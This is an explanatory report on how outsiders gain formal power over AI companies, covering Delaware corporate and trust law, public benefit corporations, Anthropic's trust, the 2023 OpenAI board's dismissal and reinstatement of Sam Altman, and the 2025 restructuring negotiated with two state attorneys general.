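# Outsiders with formal power over AI companies: what they could decide and what happened

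## What it means to give outsiders formal power over a company

Several companies that develop or use AI have given people outside their management a formal say in what the company does. A nonprofit board oversees OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A group of trustees elects directors at Anthropic. Through a trust, Meta funds a board that rules on individual posts on its platforms. Other companies have set up ethics boards, consulted panels of ordinary citizens, or asked the public to help write the rules for a model's behaviour.

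In this report, an outsider is a person or body that neither manages the company nor invests in it for a return. Formal power is a right under a charter, contract, trust or law to make or block a company decision. A newspaper campaign or staff petition may change a company's decision, but neither carries such a right. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), traces the unusual governance structures at OpenAI and Anthropic to concern about AI safety.

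How much power such a right gives outsiders depends on company law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated.

### Boards and charters

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a corporation's board of directors manages its business or directs the people who do, unless the charter gives some of that work to someone else. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets the company's share classes and voting rights. Directors usually leave daily management to the company's officers, headed by a chief executive. In a start-up funded by venture capital, according to Fan and Nguyen, the board hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and budgets, and guides long-term choices such as selling the company.

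Dismissing the chief executive is the most drastic of these powers, and judges seldom second-guess it. They apply the "business judgment rule", which means that they defer to directors who decide in good faith, on good information and without a personal stake. Akin's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule* (2026) describes a recent example from a family business. (The Court of Chancery is Delaware's specialist business court.)

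Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* rules, stockholders elect a company's directors every year. Each share normally carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The main exception is a company with a staggered board, where directors' terms end in different years. Its stockholders can remove a director only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. So in an ordinary company, the investors choose the board and the board chooses the managers. Outsiders have no part in either choice unless the company's rules give them one.

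Whoever writes an outsider's power into a company's charter also has to consider who can amend the charter, because those people can usually undo any power it grants. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* provisions, the board normally has to adopt a resolution proposing an amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock then have to approve it. Suppose a charter says that no product can launch without the approval of an independent ethics council, which owns no shares. If the directors propose deleting that clause and holders of 51% of the voting stock agree, the council loses its power without having had a vote.

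Drafters have two main ways to protect the clause that gives outsiders their power. They can require a supermajority, say 85% of the stock, to change it. Under Delaware law, lowering that threshold would also take an 85% vote. This makes the clause harder to remove, but a large enough block of investors still can. Drafters can also attach the power to a separate class of shares held by the outsiders, who then get their own vote on any amendment that would harm the class's special rights.

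Powers granted outside the charter tend to be weaker. If a board creates a safety committee by resolution, it can generally abolish the committee the same way. The Delaware Code's *Powers* provisions also allow a company to promise a stockholder by contract that it will get a named person's consent before it acts, but no one can enforce that promise against the company where it conflicts with the charter. In a nonprofit without stock, a majority of the governing body can amend the charter alone unless the charter requires members to approve.

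### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* rules, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter.

The duty gives directors more freedom than they would have at an ordinary corporation. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that directors of a public benefit corporation who approve a change of control do not have to maximise stockholder value, according to a same-day summary by the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control generally have to seek the best price they can reasonably get. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned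 a financing deal at MPower Financing, a company that helps international students pay for their studies.

Forcing directors to pursue the public purpose is much harder. They owe no duty under these rules to the people who are supposed to benefit. If someone with standing sues, a director's decision satisfies these rules if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Even a director who fails that test has not acted disloyally or in bad faith if there was no conflict of interest and the charter does not say otherwise. This matters because a company can shield its directors from damages for carelessness.

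Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together. If the company's shares are listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. For example, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock to sue an unlisted AI company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million if it were listed. The older text of the Delaware Code, *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the threshold only to derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. The current text applies it to every kind of action to enforce the balance.

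Customers, employees, neighbours and members of the public therefore cannot bring such a case, however badly a decision affects them, unless they also hold the stock. Delaware's Attorney General can ask a court to dissolve a corporation or stop it from doing unauthorised business, but that is a different and less targeted action than arguing that directors struck the balance wrongly.

Outsiders may not learn much about the balance either. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but it has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws (its internal rules) require that. The rules also set no special vote for giving up the status, so the ordinary amendment procedure applies unless the charter requires more. The legal form protects directors who want to put the public purpose ahead of a higher price, but it does little to make other directors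 do so.

### Special shares and purpose trusts

A company can give outsiders firmer power by issuing them a special share, which carries a governance right, such as electing directors, but little or no claim on profit. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions let a company give each class of stock full, limited or no voting power, along with special rights. Venture capital funds have long bought preferred shares that often let them elect directors and veto major actions, and they use those rights to protect their investments. A special share gives similar rights to people who haven't invested in the company.

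The seats are fairly secure once the charter creates them. Only holders of the special class can remove that class's directors without cause. If one of those seats falls vacant, the class's remaining directors fill it, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

Drafters can limit outsiders' power from the start, because a share's rights may depend on an outside event or on another body's decision. For example, a right to elect directors might begin only after the company has raised a certain sum. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how the trustees' powers begin gradually in this way and how a supermajority of stockholders can change those powers without the trustees' consent.

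An individual who owned the special share might sell it, die, or use it for private ends. A purpose trust addresses these risks by giving the share to trustees who must use it for a stated aim. Ordinary private trusts have beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, who can take careless trustees to court. A purpose trust need not have beneficiaries, so it may be unclear who would challenge trustees who neglected the purpose.

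Delaware law provides for an "enforcer" who can hold trustees to the trust's purpose. According to the current statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the trust document can name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody named is willing and able to serve. Unless the document rules it out, someone with a particular interest in the purpose, and not just a general public interest, may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The document may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. A trust for the good of humanity can therefore be valid even though almost nobody has the right to enforce it. These rules took their present form in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, approved in August 2025, and they cover older trusts as well as new ones.

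Trustees also have to agree among themselves. By default, three or more trustees decide by majority and two must both agree, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The trust document can change this.

### Four kinds of power

Outsiders' powers come in four main kinds, which companies can combine.

- Choosing the decision-makers. A fund that holds preferred shares elects one of a start-up's directors, and the director then votes on whatever comes before the board.
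- Vetoing a decision. The same fund can block a sale of the start-up. It cannot make the other owners sell, or pick the buyer.
- Deciding a class of cases. A bank agrees in writing to carry out an independent panel's ruling whenever a customer appeals against a closed account. The panel settles each appeal but has no say over the bank's general rules for closing accounts.
- Advising. An ethics panel recommends that a company drop a product, and the managers read the recommendation and launch the product anyway.

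A decision is binding if the company has promised in writing to carry it out, and advisory if the company may decline it. Advisory power can matter more than binding power. For example, a panel might make the final decision on thousands of small disputes but only advise on the one policy that causes them. Binding decisions also depend on the company keeping its promise, so it matters whether anyone can go to court if the company breaks it.

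### Four seats out of seven

The power to choose a company's board is the easiest of these powers to overrate. It looks like the strongest because the board can do nearly everything else.

Outsiders might elect four directors of a seven-seat board through a special share, while investors elect the other three. Under the default rules, four directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. If all seven attend and the outsiders' four directors vote together, they win every ordinary vote. But if one of the four votes with the investors' directors, the outsiders' side loses 4–3, and if one is absent and the other six split evenly, the motion fails.

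The outsiders cannot dictate how the four directors vote. *Fiduciary Duties* (Jenkins, 2026) reports an April 2026 Court of Chancery ruling, *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, in which Vice Chancellor Laster explained that directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole. A director who instead serves the group that appointed him breaches the duty of loyalty. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its public purpose, but they, not the outsiders, do the weighing. The four could consider the outsiders' case for delaying a product in good faith, disagree, and lawfully vote to launch it.

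Directors have gone against their sponsors in this way. In 2010 Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried to buy its competitor Airgas, whose board blocked the bid with a "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive. Air Products nominated three candidates for the Airgas board, and the stockholders elected all three. Morris James' *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* (2011) recounts that the new directors hired their own advisers and concluded that the offer was too low. One of them told the board, "We have to protect the pill." The judge quoted the remark in the 2011 opinion, FindLaw's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, and ruled for Airgas. The directors' duty is the same as it would be under a special share, though the parallel isn't exact because Air Products nominated these directors without having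 the sole right to elect them.

The Airgas fight also shows why the number of seats matters. The company's founder, Peter McCausland, lost his seat on the board in the same election. Eight days later the company enlarged the board from nine seats to ten and gave him the new one. Outsiders who held four of seven seats would lose their majority if a company added two seats and filled them with its own choices. To keep their majority, outsiders need a charter that fixes the size of the board or guarantees them a majority whatever its size.

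The outsiders can replace a director who disappoints them. Doing so may influence the board's next vote, but it usually comes too late to change the decision they objected to.

### Questions to ask of each arrangement

The law leaves many of the details to whoever drafts the documents, so two arrangements with similar names can differ greatly. Five questions cover most of the differences.

1. What could the outsiders decide without the company's consent? This covers the kind of power, its subject matter, and any route by which directors or stockholders could override or abolish it.

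2. Who chose the outsiders, who paid them, and who could remove them? A panel whose members depend on the chief executive for reappointment may hesitate to use even a strong veto.

3. What information did they get? The Delaware Code lets a director examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A stockholder with a proper purpose can demand a shorter list, including board minutes and materials that went to the board, and must show a compelling need to get much beyond it. A worrying test result that managers never sent to the board could easily fall outside that list. Outsiders with neither a seat nor a share depend on what the company has agreed to tell them.

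4. Who could enforce their rights? It might be the outsiders themselves, a large stockholder, a named enforcer or a public official. Sometimes it is nobody except the company that made the promise.

5. What happened under pressure? Outsiders can hold a right for years without using it. The informative moments come when their decision would cost the company revenue, a product launch, its investors' support or its chief executive, as when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. A veto that nobody has used is hard to read: managers may have taken care never to provoke it, or the people holding it may not have dared.

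## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

The board that dismissed Sam Altman governed a nonprofit. OpenAI started in 2015 as a research charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and raised money for it from investors. That structure lasted until October 2025, when the board's chair announced a restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

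### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit they negotiated in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so a firm that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. (Despite its name, this Charter is a published statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation.)

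The nonprofit's board controlled the company through a subsidiary that the nonprofit owned outright. According to Fan and Nguyen, the rules required directors to use their powers to further the mission and let the board decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. That decision could have large financial consequences, because Microsoft's licences and commercial terms did not extend to AGI.

OpenAI also restricted its directors' financial interests. Only a minority of them could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The independent directors (those who did not work for OpenAI) held no equity, and Altman held none directly.

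Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, much of it as cloud computing rather than cash. Unlike most lead investors in start-ups, it had no board seat and no vote.

Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, investors could not replace the board. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* reports that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members. It describes the board as answerable only to itself, which slightly overstates the case, because state attorneys general could enforce the leaders' duty to the charitable purpose, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the later restructuring, points out.

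The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting the company's funders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told a jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was a paid expert for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and lost before a jury in May 2026 (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). But a review that OpenAI commissioned reached much the same conclusion about the board's authority. Fan and Nguyen, however, cite a press report from the time that it was unclear whether so sudden a dismissal had breached Microsoft's contract.

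### Three outsiders and one insider

In March 2023 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in OpenAI, left the board. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes the six directors who remained. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

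Removing a director required four of the board's six votes, so the three outsiders needed an insider to vote with them, and Sutskever did.

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, reproduced on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He did not call it a plan, because it had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures from the board created that majority.

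Sutskever raised his concerns with the independent directors, who asked him for supporting material. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a second memo criticising Brockman.

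Toner's seat was in question by then. In October 2023 she had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a competitor. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, Altman's critics would have had three of the six votes. That may help explain why they acted quickly after waiting so long.

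### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive and director. Brockman did not take part in the meeting. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The board made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job.

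Brockman resigned that day. Three more people left with him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had heard the news about a minute before the public did. It first responded that it remained "committed to Mira and their team", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Another investor told Fortune (2023) that nobody had informed the investors.

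By Saturday news organisations were reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted Altman back. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other. He opposed the merger, and he recalled Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

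The merger was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that made safety harder to prioritise. But it also exposed the independent directors to a charge of divided loyalty, even though they held no equity in OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen note that McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, and that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement, had major ties to Anthropic. They also describe D'Angelo's chatbot platform, Poe, as a competitor to OpenAI, though D'Angelo disputes that.

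At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. A director of an ordinary company could hardly defend that reply, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to the mission, so Toner was at least addressing a question the board was supposed to ask. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that the answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

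On Sunday the board lost the support of its new chief executive, Murati, who had moved to rehire Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. During those days Altman asked her by text whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to messages quoted in Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming service Twitch, and she returned to her old post.

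Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research lab. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and then resigned. Those figures are from Fan and Nguyen; Good Morning America reported that nearly all of 800 employees signed.

The employees wrote in the letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and proposed new independent directors, including Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

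Many of the signatories had money at stake as well as jobs. The investment firm Thrive was planning to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* calculates that at this price the early investor Khosla Ventures had turned $50 million into $4.3 billion on paper. A company without Altman and most of its researchers would have been worth far less.

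Shear also turned against the directors who had just appointed him, threatening to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and by Wednesday Altman and Brockman had their jobs back.

Under the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined as a member. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. In a message to staff that OpenAI published the week after the settlement, Altman wrote, "we didn't lose a single employee."

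### What the directors said they were not told

Six months later, on the TED AI Show podcast, Toner gave examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, reproduces what she said. In the best-known example, she said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.

Altman did not deny Toner's claim. He replied that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts Toner's claim but doubts that the incident amounts to misconduct, since nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule about what to report. That seems right for the single incident. Toner's testimony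 at the 2026 trial made the incident look more typical and less shocking. She said it had not surprised her, because she was used to a board that wasn't very well informed, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge.

A second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the fund. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start it, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up control of the fund in 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the directors had reason to want to know about his ownership, because the rule that kept directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts could work only if the board knew each director's financial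 interests.

Toner's complaint about safety was more serious but much less specific. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. Musk's lawyers later gave a possible example. They contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was giving an opinion on facts the lawyers still had to prove.

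Sutskever's memo also covered the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and on this point the deposition weakens the case against Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the company's safety board, Sutskever said he did not know. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only from what others had told him.

Toner's last example was the attempt to remove her, in which she said Altman lied to other directors to turn them against her. The evaluation quotes a New York Times account in which he told them that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and McCauley called that "absolutely false". Altman said publicly that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

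In 2024 Toner was the only named person who had accused Altman of lying to the board in that effort, and nobody had published a document to support her. The trial added sworn evidence about his wider conduct. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and described repeated crises stemming from Altman's behaviour. Murati said that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever repeated in court the accusation of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

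Four named witnesses are much stronger evidence than one, but some of them relied on others' accounts. Sutskever said he "fully believed" what Murati told him, and the independent directors relied partly on his memo, so much of the case against Altman traces back to her. But Sutskever also described, from his own experience, a dispute in which Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Toner and McCauley spoke from their own years on the board.

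Altman also testified. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report itself.

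According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons for dismissing him. The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had hurried, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

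Based on these findings, the new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. The findings are narrower than that response suggests. A board with discretion to dismiss a chief executive can do so even when his conduct doesn't require it. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they were wise to act on their loss of trust.

Taylor and Summers, replying to an article by Toner and McCauley in The Economist, said the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made Altman's replacement necessary. They added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reports that Shear had likewise written in November that the board did not remove Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. Toner's complaint, however, was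 that she could not rely on what Altman told the board, including what he said about safety processes. A director who objects to no product can still conclude that she cannot oversee safety if she is given bad information. At trial, according to a Reuters report carried by WEVE, Sutskever testified that the way Altman behaved did not help with any ambitious aim, and he counted building AGI safely among those aims.

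Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution about the review they supervised and the summary their board released. But the departing directors had asked the two men to serve, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shown the report to its staff or the public. Companies seldom publish such reports, according to the evaluation of Toner's interview, but without this one outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the accusations.

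### Why the board gave way

The directors kept their legal power throughout those five days. No court overruled them, and no investor could outvote them. The departure of Altman and Brockman from the board increased the independent directors' voting power, leaving them with three of the four remaining seats. They could therefore have kept Shear in charge even after Sutskever changed his mind.

They may have retreated because their case was weak. Sutskever conceded that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences his memo described, because it "didn't occur to me". He had also repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Paul Graham, its co-founder, has said it would be wrong to say Altman was "fired". Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

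But the employees who signed the letter were not rejecting the memo. Sutskever had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it, except probably Murati, and the board had published none of it. If the evidence was too weak, that would have affected the outcome indirectly, by making the directors reluctant to show it to anyone.

The board dismissed Altman with little preparation. Sutskever, one of the four directors responsible, testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Within two days, the interim chief executive the board had picked was trying to bring Altman back. The board discussed a merger with a competitor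 only after the crisis had begun.

Directors who believed that Altman would stop them if he found out had a reason not to warn Microsoft or consult the staff, but much less reason to have no explanation ready for Friday afternoon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, argues that this silence doomed the dismissal, if it ever had a chance. He cites Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought the decision mistaken but not unreasonable, and believed the board owed everyone involved a clear and convincing explanation once it had acted. An internal memo made matters worse by telling staff that the dismissal "was not made in response to malfeasance". Shear's threat to resign is the best evidence that the silence did harm. The directors had chosen him themselves and he had no history with the company's factions, yet they could not give him an explanation that satisfied him.

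Murati's actions are hard to reconcile with this explanation. She had supplied most of the screenshots, so she knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, but she still pressed for his return and signed the letter. More openness might have won over Shear and some of the staff, but her example suggests that a person could believe many of the accusations and still prefer Altman to the company's collapse.

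That preference gave employees and investors their leverage. A mass resignation is usually hard to organise, because each person who leaves risks unemployment and cannot be sure that others will follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk and would have kept the team together. It also meant that the directors could not save the mission by standing by the dismissal, because the same people would probably have built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. According to Mowshowitz's notes, Toner said on the podcast that employees backed Altman because they had heard only two options: his return with a board he controlled, or the end of OpenAI.

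Nobody has shown how many of the signatories were protecting their shares and how many were acting out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or fear for their work. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that at OpenAI and Anthropic "superstakeholders", people with large claims on future profits, push the companies towards profit even where shareholders have little formal power. The planned share sale fits that argument, as does the conclusion of Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

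The best explanation for the board's reversal is that nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The directors' silence and poor planning probably made that threat larger than it had to be. If they had secured Murati's public support, warned Microsoft and published even a few verified examples, the staff might have been divided, though the board might still have lost.

In return for the directors' agreement to leave, D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman returned without theirs, and an outside firm examined what had happened. These gains proved modest, as Altman was back on the board by March 2024, alongside three new directors with experience of running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried after his return because the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

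## OpenAI's foundation, its safety committee and two attorneys general

In December 2024, nine months after Altman regained his board seat, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit kept some of its control.

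### How two states changed the plan

Two elected officials, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, strongly influenced OpenAI's restructuring and could each have challenged it in court. An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, whose job includes supervising charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, including those incorporated elsewhere.

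Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials for the change. The department has an interest in saying so, but Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the restructuring, largely agrees. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that the attorneys general required most of the improvements on the December plan.

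Negotiations went on for almost six more months. California's agreement with OpenAI is dated 27 October 2025. Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October, the day the restructuring took effect. Each state agreed not to object to the deal in return for about 20 commitments, but neither approved it.

The table condenses a comparison that Not For Private Gain drew up.

| | Before (2019–2025) | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
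|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's say over AGI | Would govern it | None | None beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's finances | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the investors' caps | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

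The warrant gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation got a fair price for its unlimited claim on profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain also worries that the warrant rewards speed, and so might sway the Foundation when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

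Elon Musk's lawsuit, which he lost before a jury in May 2026, did not undo any of this. The jury ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the two states. The trial matters here mainly because the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified under oath.

### Who can enforce the agreements

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between the attorney general and the nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the contract ends only if both parties agree in writing. It gives employees, users and campaigners no right to enforce it.

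OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, is not a party to the memorandum in its own right. If it broke one of the commitments, California's claim would on its face be against the Foundation, which would then have to make the company comply. The lawyer who signed for the Foundation was deputy general counsel of one of its operating subsidiaries.

The attorneys general also have their older powers over charities. The Foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public, and either attorney general can sue if they neglect those duties. Under Not For Private Gain's reading of the law, they could sue directors who appointed people hostile to the mission to the company's board, or who allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a case would be harder to win than one over a missed deadline, because a court would have to find that the directors had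 breached their duty, not just made a bad decision. California's promise not to object also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told it, and the state reserved all its rights.

### Choosing the company's directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, called Class N. As long as it keeps those shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter also lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

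Investors would find that difficult. With 26% of the votes against them, they would need about nine-tenths of the other shares to reach two-thirds, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements. But a director who expects investors to be hostile might still take the possibility into account.

The Class N shares also give the Foundation vetoes. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the business or any material part of its assets, or to issue new shares that vote on directors (except some shares issued in acquisitions). The Foundation can enforce these rights itself as a shareholder. It can also surrender them, since under the memorandum its own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

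When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except one also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, including Altman. The Foundation's directors would therefore mostly be overseeing themselves. For this reason, both states required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on OpenAI Group's board. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their two sets of duties.

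A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that test.

### Safety and security decisions

The company's directors balance profit against the mission on most matters, as directors of any public benefit corporation do, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The California Attorney General required OpenAI Group to put this rule in its charter, which bars directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on those issues.

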